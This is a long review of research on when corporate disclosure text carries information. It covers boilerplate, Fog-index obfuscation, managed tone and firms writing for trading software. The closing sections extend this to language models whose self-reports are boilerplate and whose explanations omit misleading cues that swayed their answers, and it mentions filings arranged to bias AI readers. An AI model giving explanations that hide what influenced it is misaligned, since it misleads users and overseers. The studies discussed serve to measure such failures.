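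GameStop presented its 2011 results differently than Kim and Nikolaev do. The opening pages of its *2011 Annual Report* show revenue rising from $9,474 million to $9,550 million and earnings per share from $2.65 to $2.87. The $2.87 has an asterisk, which usually signals an adjusted figure, so profitability may still have fallen on the measure Kim and Nikolaev used. The example illustrates how context could matter, but it is less clear-cut than they suggest. It also shows that companies can choose which numbers to put first, as well as which words to use.

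### Earnings calls and what analysts believe

In *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs*, Giuseppe Matera (2025) compared the text with a much more demanding baseline of 446 numerical variables, including financial statements, stock characteristics, the earnings surprise and the share price's reaction on the day of the call. Matera used 35,203 calls on annual results by 5,370 US companies and analyzed only the managers' opening remarks. All numbers and dates were removed from the remarks before they were converted into vectors, so any gain had to come from the words. Matera trained the predictors on the earlier 70% of the calls and tested them on the latest 30%.

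The table shows the percentage of variance explained in the test set for the actual change in earnings and for the change analysts forecast within 15 days of the call.

| Years ahead | Actual change: numbers only | Actual change: numbers and text | Analysts' forecast: numbers only | Analysts' forecast: numbers and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.59 | 55.81 | 68.45 | 69.35 |
| 2 | 38.02 | 38.80 | 56.38 | 57.07 |
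| 3 | 33.26 | 35.35 | 49.43 | 50.15 |

Adding the text of management's remarks to the numbers raised the explained variance in analysts' forecasts, and in how much they disagreed, by 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points. The text alone explained roughly 25% to 40% of that variance, so most of the information in the remarks was already in the numbers. The numbers-only baseline may be slightly too strong, because it includes the share price's reaction on the day, which partly reflects investors listening to the call.

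Matera also reports that adding text reduced the squared error of the earnings predictions by 7% to 9%. Those figures come from a test that adjusts for the noise created by estimating more relationships in the larger model. The test is a sensible way to check whether the text contains any information, and it clearly does. But a forecaster's actual errors include that noise, and the percentages in the table imply that text reduced them by only about 1% to 3%. Similarly, the full model's squared error at three years was 31.6% lower than the analysts', compared with 29.6% lower for the model that used only the numbers.

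Management's remarks could influence analysts more or less than they should. To study this, Matera had Meta's Llama 3 rewrite each call to be more optimistic or to emphasize uncertainty, without changing the figures. Matera then ran the rewritten calls through two models, one trained to predict analysts' forecasts and the other to predict actual earnings. Emphasizing uncertainty lowered the predicted forecasts by 9 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the share price and predicted earnings by 41, so analysts seem to underreact to talk of uncertainty. They seem to overreact to optimism, but the size of that effect is unclear because the paper gives the same figure, 25.76 basis points, for the effect of optimism on actual earnings and for the effect of confidence.

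The experiment shows how two predictors respond to altered wording. No analyst read the rewritten calls, and no company's actual earnings correspond to them. The predictors also learned from calls in which the wording and the business changed together. Managers probably talk more about uncertainty when their prospects are worse, so adding such talk to a healthy company's call wouldn't lower its earnings. The experiment is still a useful warning about using share prices and analysts' forecasts as outcomes. If analysts respond too strongly to optimistic wording, a study that predicts their forecasts will overstate how informative that wording is.

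### Where commentary helps most

Commentary moves prices most when investors have few other sources of information. Feldman and colleagues found that tone helped explain returns in the three days around a filing, beyond accruals and the earnings surprise, for companies that no analyst followed, small companies, and those with low share prices relative to the accounting value of their equity. The later price drift linked to tone also appeared among companies with one to three analysts and medium-sized companies. Tone added nothing detectable for companies with four or more analysts, probably because analysts had already passed on most of the information.

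Bochkay and Levine, however, found that companies under high investor scrutiny have more informative MD&As. They tested how well the text predicts return on equity, which doesn't depend on what investors already know. Scrutiny might lead managers to write more useful commentary and also lead investors to learn its contents elsewhere before the filing. The text would then predict earnings well but hardly move the share price.

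Kim and Nikolaev found that the context in commentary also added most when the figures were less reliable. High accruals can be a sign of less reliable figures, because accruals depend more on managers' estimates than cash does. Bochkay and Levine found that commentary was more informative at companies with high positive accruals, and Feldman and colleagues found that its tone predicted later returns better for such companies.

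In Bochkay and Levine's study, the MD&A was also more informative when a company's performance was about to change a lot or turn out badly. Investors learn about such results only afterwards, so they can't use this to choose which reports to read, but they can look for a high risk of financial distress, which also went with more informative commentary. This seems to conflict with the finding that commentary failed in downturns, but managers may understand trouble within their own company much better than trouble in the economy. Companies with greater exposure to market risk had less informative MD&As, which fits that explanation.

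Younger companies and those more exposed to lawsuits also had less informative commentary. A young company's managers have less history to draw on. Companies that expect to be sued may choose cautious wording for legal protection, even if it is less useful to investors.

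## Boilerplate: text that stays the same when the facts change

*Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) describes a study by Nelson and Pritchard (2007), which found that companies at greater risk of lawsuits revised the cautionary language in their filings more from year to year. When the risk fell, companies left the old warnings in, so readers can't tell from such a warning whether the risk is still there.

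Text is boilerplate if it would have been much the same had the facts been different. People tend to recognize it by its stiff, vague style, which is a poor guide. A company may repeat the stock phrase "We are not a party to any material lawsuit" for ten years, but if it would remove the sentence as soon as someone sued, readers still learn each year that nobody has. Freshly written prose can also be boilerplate, if managers would have written much the same thing whatever had happened. If R is the text and S is the state it describes, R is boilerplate when the probability of each possible text is about the same in every state, so that the mutual information between R and S is close to zero.

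Dyer et al. (2017) look for repetition within a filing, across years and across companies. Repetition alone doesn't show that a sentence is boilerplate. Two banks may use the same sentence because they face the same risk. Repetition from one year to the next is better evidence, but only if the company's circumstances have changed.

### Comparing two years of commentary

Brown and Tucker (2011), in *Large-Sample Evidence on Firms’ Year-over-Year MD&A Modifications*, built a measure on this idea. They reasoned that an MD&A is potentially uninformative if it barely changes after significant economic changes at the company. Their modification score measures how much an MD&A differs from the previous year's, using cosine similarity. This method turns each document into a list of word counts, A and B, and computes

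cosine similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

The numerator multiplies the two counts for each word and adds up the results, and the denominator adjusts for the length of the lists. The similarity is 1 if the documents use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common. Less similar documents get higher modification scores.

The measure compares wording and ignores meaning. "We expect demand to rise" and "We expect demand to fall" have four of their five words in common, so their similarity is 0.8. "We expect demand to rise" and "We think sales will grow" have only "we" in common, so their similarity is 0.2, although they make nearly the same forecast. The problem is less serious in a long document, because a company usually needs new words to describe a business that has changed.

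Brown and Tucker found that companies with larger recent economic changes modified their MD&As more, so the average MD&A is not pure boilerplate. Share prices also reacted more strongly to filings with higher modification scores, but analysts' revisions to their earnings forecasts were unrelated to the scores. Over the decade they studied, MD&As became longer while modification scores fell, and the price reaction to a given score weakened. Brown and Tucker suggest that MD&As had become less useful. Cohen and colleagues dispute this, arguing that investors may fail to react to useful information.

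### What happened after companies changed their wording

Cohen and colleagues collected about 87,000 annual and 258,000 quarterly reports that US companies filed from 1995 to 2014. They removed the numerical tables and compared each report with the company's report for the same period a year earlier, because reports also vary by season. For example, a toy retailer's report on its Christmas quarter differs from its report on the spring quarter.

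They measured similarity in four ways, one of which was cosine similarity. Another, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of distinct words that appear in both documents by the number that appear in either. The two sentences about demand rising and falling share four of their six distinct words, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.67. The minimum edit measure counts the fewest changes needed to turn one document into the other. The side-by-side measure counts the words that a tool like Track Changes in Microsoft Word marks as altered, relative to the documents' length.

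Each month, Cohen and colleagues sorted companies into fifths by how much the wording of their filings had changed. Their portfolio held shares in the fifth with the least change and bets against the fifth with the most. A company entered the portfolio in the month after it filed and stayed for three months. The main tests weighted companies by market value, so that thousands of tiny companies could not produce the result. The table shows the monthly return in basis points, before and after adjusting for standard factors that help explain share returns. The three-factor version adjusts for the overall market, company size and the ratio of book value to market value. The five-factor version adds momentum and liquidity.

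| Similarity measure | Unadjusted | After three factors | After five factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 34 | 35 | 34 |
| Jaccard | 56 | 54 | 46 |
| Minimum edit | 39 | 46 | 37 |
| Side-by-side | 50 | 58 | 51 |

The gap is 34 to 58 basis points a month, or up to about 7% a year, and is statistically significant in every cell. It doesn't depend much on how similarity is defined, which is reassuring because each measure is crude.

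The 34 to 58 basis points summarize the evidence much better than the paper's best-known figure, which is much larger. The abstract of the journal version, by Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020), gives a return of "up to 188 basis points per month", or over 22% a year. That figure comes from sorting companies only by changes to their risk-factor sections, using Jaccard similarity and giving every company equal weight. The same test with cosine similarity was not statistically significant, and Cohen and colleagues call their results for individual sections "suggestive but not definitive". The working paper's table also prints the 188 as 0.02 in a column that should show percentages, apparently because some rows are in decimals.

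Changes in wording also predicted returns in regressions that controlled for the earnings surprise, company size, book-to-market ratio and past returns. When Jaccard similarity fell by one standard deviation, monthly returns were about 11 basis points lower. Similarity by itself explained well under 1% of the variance in returns, so it is useful across thousands of companies but a weak predictor for any one of them.

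Companies that changed their wording more also tended to have lower profits and sales two quarters later. The regressions behind this finding compare each company with its own average, but they don't control for its current profits. A company might rewrite its report because profits have already fallen, which anyone could see in the accounts. This finding is therefore weaker evidence that the wording adds information than the finding on returns.

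### Why prices did not move at filing

Cohen and colleagues found no detectable price reaction to changed wording in the ten days before or after a filing. Over the next six months, the gap in returns between companies that changed their wording and those that didn't widened and did not reverse, which is further evidence against overreaction.

The main example is Baxter International, a medical products company. In its report for 2008, Baxter warned of possible "additional charges" related to its Colleague infusion pumps. In its report for 2009, filed in February 2010, it changed this to "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". Mentions of the pump rose from 28 to 79, and mentions of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, from 28 to 48. The share price hardly moved. In late April and early May, the New York Times reported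 that the FDA was tightening its oversight of such pumps and that Baxter was recalling the Colleague. Baxter's shares fell more than 20% in the two weeks around the articles.

The SEC's download records give a more systematic test than a single striking example, which a researcher can look for after the fact. Cohen and colleagues identified reports for which many investors had downloaded both the new version and the previous year's. For these reports, prices reacted to changes in wording at the time of filing, and the changes predicted later returns less well. This is consistent with the usual delay coming from investors not comparing the two documents, although the drop in predictive power was statistically significant at the 5% level for only two of the four similarity measures.

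Companies can also make the comparison for the reader. About a third of reports contained phrases such as "compared to last year". Among companies that wrote this way about their financial results, the portfolio earned 9 basis points a month, which is indistinguishable from zero, compared with 53 among the others. Financial tables normally put last year's figure beside this year's, but a reader must find last year's report and read both to compare the prose.

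The pattern seems to have continued after publication. Nguyen (2026), who works at the asset manager Research Affiliates and is not the Nguyen who co-wrote *Lazy Prices*, used Jaccard similarity to measure changes in wording for the 1,000 largest US stocks from April 1995 to September 2025. The third of companies whose wording changed least outperformed the third whose wording changed most by 2.9% a year. For 2015 to 2025, after the original sample ended, the gap was about 4.1%. Share prices again did not react sharply at filing. Research Affiliates has a commercial interest in such strategies, and large, stable companies did unusually well in that decade, so the larger gap may not last. But the later period is a useful test because Cohen and colleagues could not have fitted their method to it.

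### Why a break in routine is informative

Copying last year's text is cheap, and a new sentence may need approval from lawyers. Companies therefore have a reason to leave the text alone until something happens. In an invented group of 1,000 companies, 100 are heading for trouble. Half of these change their wording, compared with 5% of the healthy companies:

| | Changed wording | Kept wording | Total |
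|---|---|---|---|
| Heading for trouble | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Healthy | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Before comparing reports, an investor gives each company a 10% chance of trouble. If a company has changed its wording, the chance rises to 53%, because 50 of the 95 companies that changed theirs are heading for trouble. If it hasn't, the chance falls to 5.5%, or 50 out of 905. The investor doesn't have to understand or believe the new sentence. An unchanged sentence is also slightly good news, but only because companies sometimes change it. If companies heading for trouble changed their wording as rarely as healthy ones, both chances would stay at 10%.

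In the reports that Cohen and colleagues studied, 86% of wording changes were negative in tone, and the positive changes predicted higher returns. The researchers suggest that the imbalance arises partly because shareholders mostly sue over bad news that a company left out. Managers also have many other places to announce good news.

Citigroup's reports before the financial crisis are an example of this kind of change. According to Nguyen, the Jaccard similarity of the bank's annual report to the previous one fell from 0.72 for 2006 to 0.50 for 2007. Citigroup had added a section on its exposure to real estate and stopped reporting "return on risk capital", a measure it had featured prominently. An investor who read only the new report would not know that Citigroup had dropped the measure.

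Similarity rose slightly at four other large US banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America. Nguyen takes this as a sign that the measure detected a problem specific to Citigroup. But the crisis affected the other banks too, so their steady wording could also mean that they didn't update their reports to reflect it. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a measured signal of how much each bank's position had changed, such as its mortgage losses.

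Steady wording does not rule out fraud. Nguyen notes that this measure gave little warning of the collapses of Enron and WorldCom, where managers were concealing the problem. It also gave little warning at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed too quickly for its next report to show the problem.

### Bloat measures length, not response

Kim and colleagues proposed a different way to detect uninformative text in the withdrawn paper on ChatGPT summaries. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to summarize MD&As and earnings calls with no limit on length. They then defined a document's *bloat* as the proportion of its length that the summary removed:

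bloat = (original length − summary length) / original length

A 10,000-word MD&A that the model reduces to 2,500 words has a bloat of 0.75. That was about the average for MD&As, and the average for earnings calls was about 0.70. Disney's score was highest for its November 2022 call, in which executives spent considerable time on the company's upcoming 100th anniversary and the chief executive mentioned a family visit to Disneyland. The summary left out the visit but kept the losses in the division that included streaming.

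The paper reported that bloat was higher when companies made losses, and that share prices were less efficient when bloat was high. Because the paper was withdrawn, these results are not good evidence. The measure is still worth considering, but it does not detect boilerplate. A one-page statement that a company copies every year may be impossible to shorten and so score low, while a long, repetitive account of a new disaster would score high. The score may also depend on how long the model's summaries tend to be. If it wrote 500 words about every document, a 5,000-word document would score 0.90 and a 10,000-word document 0.95, whatever they contained. A better test would summarize two years of reports and check whether the summaries change when the company's circumstances do.

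### When AI drafts the disclosure

Companies can now use language models to write disclosure text. In Esade's *When AI writes risk*, a co-author describes a study of more than five million sentences from US risk-factor sections from 2019 to 2024. The researchers found 38% more AI-generated sentences after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Sections with more AI-generated text were shorter and easier to read, but also more repetitive from year to year and less specific to the company. Investors traded less after these filings, and price reactions were smaller and slower.

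*More Than Human* reaches a more favourable conclusion about AI-generated language in earnings calls from 2015 to 2024. Calls with more of it were associated with larger market responses to earnings releases, smaller gaps between the shares' buying and selling prices, and smaller errors in analysts' forecasts. These benefits were greater when the chief executive's style was unclear or inconsistent in tone. Managers with stronger incentives to mislead investors used less AI-generated text, which makes it less likely that companies were mainly using AI to deceive.

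Both results could be right, because risk sections and earnings calls have different problems. An executive who explains things badly on an earnings call may have useful information that a model can help express. In the terms used earlier, the model would increase usable information without adding facts. In a risk section, the most useful part may be an awkward detail about one supplier or lawsuit, and a model that smooths the prose may remove it. Companies that write these sections with lawsuits in mind may also prefer general wording.

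The two studies also measure different things, and the risk-factor study's measures, repetition and specificity, are closer to boilerplate. Its market results are harder to interpret, because a weak reaction may mean that the company had little news. *Lazy Prices* also shows that investors can fail to react to text that contains news. In the study of calls, the response to an earnings release partly reflects the earnings figures. The smaller forecast errors are better evidence that the words helped, although analysts also make smaller errors about companies that are easy to forecast.

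Neither set of correlations shows what AI drafting caused. Companies with nothing new to say may be more willing to let a model write their risk sections, and their filings would have attracted little trading anyway. The launch of ChatGPT doesn't solve this problem, because every company could start using it at the same time and chose for itself whether to do so. *More Than Human* uses instrumental variables, a method that relies on something that makes companies use more AI but has no other connection to how informative their calls are. If that condition holds, the study is better evidence of a causal effect, but otherwise its estimate can be as misleading as the plain correlation.

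Both also depend on software that guesses which text came from AI. If the 38% rise is relative to the rate before ChatGPT, then the earlier rate was already almost three-quarters of the later one, when few companies could have been using such tools. The detector may have been flagging polished or formulaic writing by people. This would be a serious problem for the risk-factor study, which reports that AI produces formulaic writing. Earnings calls offer a check, because AI can more easily draft the prepared remarks than the answers to analysts. *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure* found that AI-like text increased in the prepared remarks after early 2023 but not in the answers, which is the expected pattern if detectors are picking up at least some real use of AI.

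A more direct test would start with companies that had just lost a major customer or faced a large lawsuit, and compare how much the AI-drafted and human-drafted sections changed. It would have to exclude the year a company first used AI, because the wording might change throughout that year's report even if nothing had happened to the business.

### Changing a model's state and asking the same question

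The same test is easier to run on language models because researchers can change the facts themselves. They keep the question about the model fixed, change the task or the model's state, and see whether the self-report changes. For example, they could ask "How sure are you?" after easy and difficult problems, or "What did you base that on?" with and without a hint in the user's message. They should first confirm that the change had an effect, for instance that the hint altered the model's answers. If the hint didn't alter them, there is no reason to expect the model's explanation to change.

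Word comparisons are less useful for chatbots. A company with nothing new to report can copy last year's paragraph, but a chatbot usually samples its words at random and may phrase the same content differently each time. Changing "I'm fairly confident" to "I feel quite sure about this" would look like a large modification. Researchers therefore need to ask the question several times in each state to measure how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. They can then train a classifier to predict the state from the self-report and test it on new cases. If its AUROC is about 0.5, the classifier does no better than chance, and by that test the self-report is boilerplate.

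Agarwal's recipe experiment includes a test for boilerplate, because the list of ingredients stayed the same while the dish changed. The model's statements predicted its recipes better than each ingredient's omission rate did, so the statements must have changed with the dish in a way that matched the recipes. This is good evidence that a model's statement about its own plans can be more than boilerplate. We can infer little from it about statements on inner states such as calm or distress, because there is no later recipe to compare them with.

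Developers can train a chatbot to give a stock answer to questions about its inner states, such as "I'm an AI and have no feelings" or "Nobody knows whether I have feelings." The answer may be correct, but if the model gives it in every state researchers can produce, it can't help them tell those states apart. It also doesn't show that the states are the same, since training may have made the answer constant without removing the differences in activations. A rating from 1 to 10 can fail in the same way if it stays constant while a probe's score changes.

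Suppose researchers run 100 conversations and put a misleading hint in half of them. After each one, they ask the model whether anything improper affected its answer. It always replies, "Something may have influenced me without my knowing." The reply is true every time, but a reader who sees it still thinks there is a 50% chance that the conversation contained a hint, so their uncertainty is still 1 bit.

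Now suppose another model gives this reply in 45 of the 50 conversations without a hint, but in only 20 of the 50 with one. It says something else in the other 35 conversations, 30 of which contained a hint. A reader can put the chance of a hint at 86% when the usual reply is missing and at 31% when it appears. The reader's average uncertainty falls to about 0.79 bits. This works even if the new replies never mention the hint, because the reader only has to know what the model usually says.

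## Complex language and managed tone: obfuscation or information

Unlike boilerplate, obfuscation varies with a company's circumstances, since managers have more reason to write unclearly when they have bad news. An investor who knew this could treat difficult prose as a warning without understanding what it says. But some reports are difficult because the business is complex, and their difficult passages may be the most informative.

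### Foggy reports and short-lived profits

Li (2006), in *Annual Report Readability, Current Earnings, and Earnings Persistence*, a draft of a paper published in 2008, measured the readability of 55,719 annual reports that US companies filed from 1994 to 2004. The main measure was the Fog index, which estimates how many years of schooling someone needs to understand a text on first reading:

Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

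A text with 25 words per sentence and 22% long words scores 18.8. A text that scores 18 or more is usually considered unreadable. The average annual report scored 19.4, compared with 15.2 for Wall Street Journal editorials.

Companies with lower earnings filed longer reports that were harder to read, but the difference in readability, measured by the Fog index, was tiny. A company at the 75th percentile of earnings had an expected Fog score about 0.05 lower than one at the 25th, while the standard deviation across reports was 1.4. This is not very surprising, because the accounts already show this year's profit. Managers gain little by obscuring it with difficult prose and could gain more by obscuring whether it will last.

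Li found a larger effect among profitable companies, whose profits were less persistent when their reports were foggier. At the 75th percentile of Fog, an extra $100 of profit this year predicted about $5 less profit next year than it did at the 25th. A similar difference in the size of accruals had about the same effect. Li's regression included accruals and many other company characteristics, so Fog added something to those measured signals, at least within the sample. But Fog did not predict whether losses would last. This counts somewhat against obfuscation, because managers who write unclearly to hide bad news should also want to hide that a loss is permanent.

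Profits were also less persistent when the management commentary contained more causal words, such as "because". Li suggests that people explain more when they are covering something up. However, a company that made a one-off gain also has more to explain, and its profit will fall next year even if the explanation is honest.

The same objection applies to Fog. Li tried to account for complicated businesses by including company size, age, volatility, mergers and the number of business segments. Together with industry and year, these explained only 8% of the variation in Fog. Most of the variation may have nothing to do with the business, or these may be poor measures of how hard a business is to describe. Companies operating in more regions had slightly less foggy reports, which makes similar measures, such as segment counts, look doubtful.

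Li also found that the link between Fog and short-lived profits was stronger at companies whose executives held more unexercised stock options, which would give them a reason to delay bad news. But Fog did not predict share returns over the next four years, so there is no sign that investors were fooled. Li calls the benefit to managers a puzzle.

### Fewer numbers, or a different shape

Hard-to-read commentary also tends to contain fewer numbers. Readability software usually ignores numbers, but sentences with numbers tend to use plainer words. For example, "Sales fell 12%" is easier to read than "Performance reflected challenging macroeconomic conditions."

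Siano and Wysocki (2019), in *The Primacy of Numbers in Financial and Accounting Disclosures*, first tested the link between numbers and Fog scores in 1,095 Wall Street Journal articles about the economy, whose writers had no company results to protect. Sentences without numbers had Fog scores about a quarter higher than sentences with them. In 77,144 management commentaries, Fog and the ratio of numbers to words had a correlation of −0.45, which is very strong for this kind of research.

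They then repeated Li's regression of Fog on current profits. Once they included the ratio of numbers to words, the relationship became much weaker and in some versions was no longer statistically significant. The relationship also lost its significance in about 20,000 quarterly filings from 1987 to 1993. Profitable companies put more numbers in their commentary, and this relationship held when the regression included Fog.

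This does not rule out obfuscation, because managers may obfuscate by leaving out numbers. If managers replace figures with vague phrases whenever results are poor, the vague phrases raise Fog, and a regression that holds the number of figures fixed removes the effect it was supposed to measure. Siano and Wysocki leave open whether numbers cause plainer writing or managers choose both together. They also do not retest the link between Fog and the persistence of profits, which was the more important of Li's two results.

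Another difficulty is that good news can be complicated too. Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, sorted companies into tenths by how their share prices moved in the three days around earnings announcements from 1994 to 2019. On four measures, including Fog, quarterly reports were most complex at companies with very good or very bad news. The differences were again small, less than 0.2 points of Fog, but a linear regression can miss most of a U-shaped relationship.

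Aghamolla and Smith explain the U shape with a model in which some investors understand technical disclosures and others don't. Managers with excellent news add technical detail so that experts can see how good the news is. Managers with terrible news add irrelevant detail so that fewer investors understand. Managers with news in between write simply, partly because experts would recognize obfuscation and mark the shares down. In this model, complex prose can signal good news on average, depending on how much information a simple version would lose.

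### Using analysts as the benchmark

Earnings calls offer a way to separate the two uses of complexity, because outsiders discuss the same business on the same call. *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures* (Bushee, Gow and Taylor, 2018) uses analysts' language as the benchmark. Analysts have little reason to obfuscate, so if their questions about a drug company are full of long words, the subject probably requires them.

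A simplified regression shows how the split works:

managers' Fog = a + b × analysts' Fog + c × business complexity + residual

The regression predicts the managers' score from the analysts' language and the business. The predicted part is the estimate of information, and the residual is the estimate of obfuscation. If the regression predicts a score of 15 for a call and the managers score 17, the extra 2 points count as obfuscation. If they score 14, the residual is −1, which means they spoke more plainly than predicted.

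To test these labels, Bushee and colleagues compared the two parts with information asymmetry, or how much more some investors know than others. According to a digest for investment professionals, *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures* (Arnold, 2018), they used 60,172 calls from 2002 to 2011 and measured asymmetry by illiquidity. Illiquidity is roughly how far a share price moves for each dollar traded. It reflects asymmetry because people are wary of trading with someone who may know more, so even a small trade can move the price.

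The information part of complexity was associated with less information asymmetry, and the obfuscation part with more. Arnold estimates, using median values, that obfuscation reduces liquidity by up to 12%. Total complexity was associated with more asymmetry, so a study that used only the total would have missed the informative part. Poorly performing companies had some of each, which is evidence against reading their difficult language simply as concealment.

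The opposite signs are good evidence that the split captures a real difference, since an arbitrary division of Fog would be unlikely to produce them. The split can still misclassify individual calls. It counts managers' needless jargon as information if analysts repeat it in their questions, and it counts a technical answer as obfuscation when an analyst asks a simple question that needs one. The residual contains everything the regression did not predict, and only some of that is likely to be deliberate.

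Bushee and Huang (2024), in *Do Analysts and Investors Efficiently Respond to Managerial Linguistic Complexity*, found that informative Fog predicted higher earnings growth and obfuscatory Fog predicted lower growth. So obfuscation can add information if the reader has a benchmark that reveals it. Analysts revised their forecasts correctly for both. Investors reacted correctly to obfuscation during the call but were slow to react to informative complexity, unless people from investment funds asked some of the questions. This suggests investors are better at spotting evasion than at understanding a difficult but useful answer.

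### Tone that the results don't explain

Researchers have applied the same idea to positive language. A company with excellent results will sound positive, so tone alone doesn't show that managers are exaggerating. In *Tone Management*, Huang, Teoh and Zhang (2014) predicted the tone of each earnings press release from the company's performance, risk and complexity. They defined *abnormal tone* as actual tone minus predicted tone. If two press releases both have a tone of 0.3, but the predicted tone is 0.3 for one and 0.1 for the other, only the second has positive abnormal tone.

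Unusually positive tone predicted lower future earnings and cash flows. Share prices rose in response to this tone at the announcement, then fell over the next one or two quarters, as if investors had believed the wording and later realized their mistake. An investor who knew about this pattern should have lowered their forecast when the language was more positive than the figures justified.

The timing is better evidence of strategy than the prediction. Abnormal tone was higher when companies issued shares, made acquisitions or only just met an earnings target, and when they later had to restate their earnings. It was lower around grants of stock options. Executives usually receive options to buy shares at the price on the day of the grant, so they benefit if the price is low that day. A complicated business might explain odd wording, but it doesn't easily explain wording that becomes more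 cheerful or more gloomy depending on which would benefit its managers.

*The Dark Side of Market Feedback* reports that chief executives whose pay was very sensitive to swings in share returns were more likely to manage tone after their industry's shares had done well. Those who managed tone also exercised more options and sold more shares around earnings announcements, before prices reversed. This is still a correlation, but optimism alone is a less convincing explanation when executives profit from the temporary price.

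Leftover tone is sometimes informative. In *The Information Content of Discretionary Tone in Interim Management Statements*, Rahman (2017) classified the statements in 1,032 trading updates from British companies by hand, then applied the same tone model. Unusually positive tone in third-quarter updates predicted higher earnings and cash flows at the end of the year, but in first-quarter updates it was mostly noise. Rahman argues that managers are less tempted to mislead late in the year because the annual results will soon show whether they were right.

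Rahman's argument explains why tone became more informative, but not why tone wasn't misleading in the first quarter. Abnormal tone may contain both spin and honest private information, in proportions that depend on the document and the occasion. If so, a predictor trained on American press releases could get the sign wrong for British trading updates.

### When companies write for software

All these measures assume that managers don't write with the measure in mind. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening?*, tested what happens when software becomes an important reader. From the SEC's download records, they classified an internet address as a machine if it downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies in a day. They also counted known web crawlers as machines. They estimated how many machine readers a company would expect for a new filing by averaging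 the machine downloads that its filings from roughly the previous year received in their first seven days.

Machine downloads of company filings rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, when they made up 78% of all downloads. The downloaders' IP addresses suggest that software often analyzed the text, though a download alone doesn't prove it. Half of the ten largest machine downloaders were hedge funds known for quantitative trading, such as Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma. Companies with more machine downloads also formatted their filings in ways that made tables and numbers easier for software to extract, which is presumably harmless.

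To test whether companies choose their words with trading software in mind, Cao and colleagues used Loughran and McDonald's 2011 publication of a negative-word list designed for company reports. Until then, researchers had mostly counted negative words with the general-purpose Harvard list, the one Feldman and colleagues used. Almost three-quarters of the negative words on that list, such as "liability", are not normally negative in finance. The new list quickly became a standard for trading software. If companies were writing for that software, those with many machine readers should have started to avoid words on the new list, but not words on the old one.

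After 2011, a company with one standard deviation more machine downloads used about 10 fewer words from the new list per 10,000 words, compared with an average of 163. Use of words from the Harvard list showed no such fall. Before 2011, companies with many machine readers and companies with few had followed similar trends, which makes it less likely that Cao and colleagues picked up a change already under way.

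The words that became rarer included "restatement", "misstatement", "declined" and "alleged". The fall was larger at companies with more machine readers, which better economic conditions alone would not explain. They may explain some of the fall, because the earlier years included the financial crisis. The published version, as Cao summarizes it, uses the 2018 release of BERT as a second event. The effect was stronger among companies that needed outside finance and those that faced less risk from lawsuits.

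The study shows that companies changed their wording, but not that negative-word counts became worse predictors. Whether they did depends on which companies changed. Suppose healthy companies use 150 negative words in every 10,000 and troubled companies use 200. The count still separates the two groups if every company cuts 50 of these per 10,000, but not if only the troubled companies do. The change was concentrated among companies seeking finance, which is worrying because they gain most from appearing healthy.

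A measure stays useful longer if evading it is risky. Nguyen's results suggest that year-to-year changes in wording kept predicting returns after *Lazy Prices* made the method public. To evade that measure, a company would have to leave a new problem out of its report, which could lead to a lawsuit. Replacing "declined" with a softer word is much less risky.

Companies may now be adapting to language models as well as word counts. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reported in May that some companies were drafting filings so that AI models would be more likely to miss or play down unwelcome information. The article doesn't name the companies or indicate how common the practice is. Its main example is a class taught by Bradford Levy at the University of Chicago, in which students try to get a more favourable reading from a model by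 reordering a filing's sections without rewriting them. This can work because some models give less attention to the middle of a long document. Other students then try to undo the bias.

Reordering removes no facts, so it reduces only the usable information for that reader. Investors can check for it by shuffling the sections and seeing whether the model's conclusion changes. AI tools also make some older forms of obfuscation less effective, since software can find a sentence on page 140 as easily as one on page 2. The overall effect on investors is therefore unclear.

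### Explanations that leave out the cue

A language model's explanation can also omit something that influenced its answer, and several studies have tested this by adding a misleading cue to the question. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), each multiple-choice question came with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue raised the rate at which four models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When the models explained their answers in a separate turn, three of them attributed the answer to the cue in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

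The cue changed most of the answers, but a reader of these explanations would rarely learn that it was there, so they are almost boilerplate as reports about the cue. They might still provide other information, such as which facts the model associates with an option.

The result depends on what counts as disclosure, and a looser definition will make the same models appear to disclose more. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) requires the reasoning to acknowledge that the model used the cue to reach or change its answer. "The professor suggests B" does not count, because it mentions the cue without giving it as a reason. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) looks for a stated decision to follow the cue, but notes that even this doesn't show that the stated decision caused the answer.

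It also matters where researchers look. *Lie to Me* found acknowledgements of hints in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers, which *Lie to Me* (2026) interprets as systematic suppression. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) found a similar gap on medical questions. Three models failed to disclose a misleading cue in 2% to 19% of their traces, but in 10% to 93% of the responses that a user would see. The cue was either a bare statement of the wrong answer or an invented piece of evidence for it:

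| Model | Cue | Responses that don't disclose it | Share of those that chose the cued answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | Answer | 73% | 88% |
| R1-14B | Evidence | 10% | 9% |
| OSS-120B | Answer | 93% | 72% |
| OSS-120B | Evidence | 54% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | Answer | 87% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | Evidence | 52% | 2% |

When GPT-5.4 didn't mention a cue in its prompt, it had almost always ignored the cue if it was invented evidence, but had usually followed it if it was a bare answer. A user who doesn't know which kind of cue was in the prompt therefore can't tell whether a missing disclosure means the model probably ignored the cue or probably followed it.

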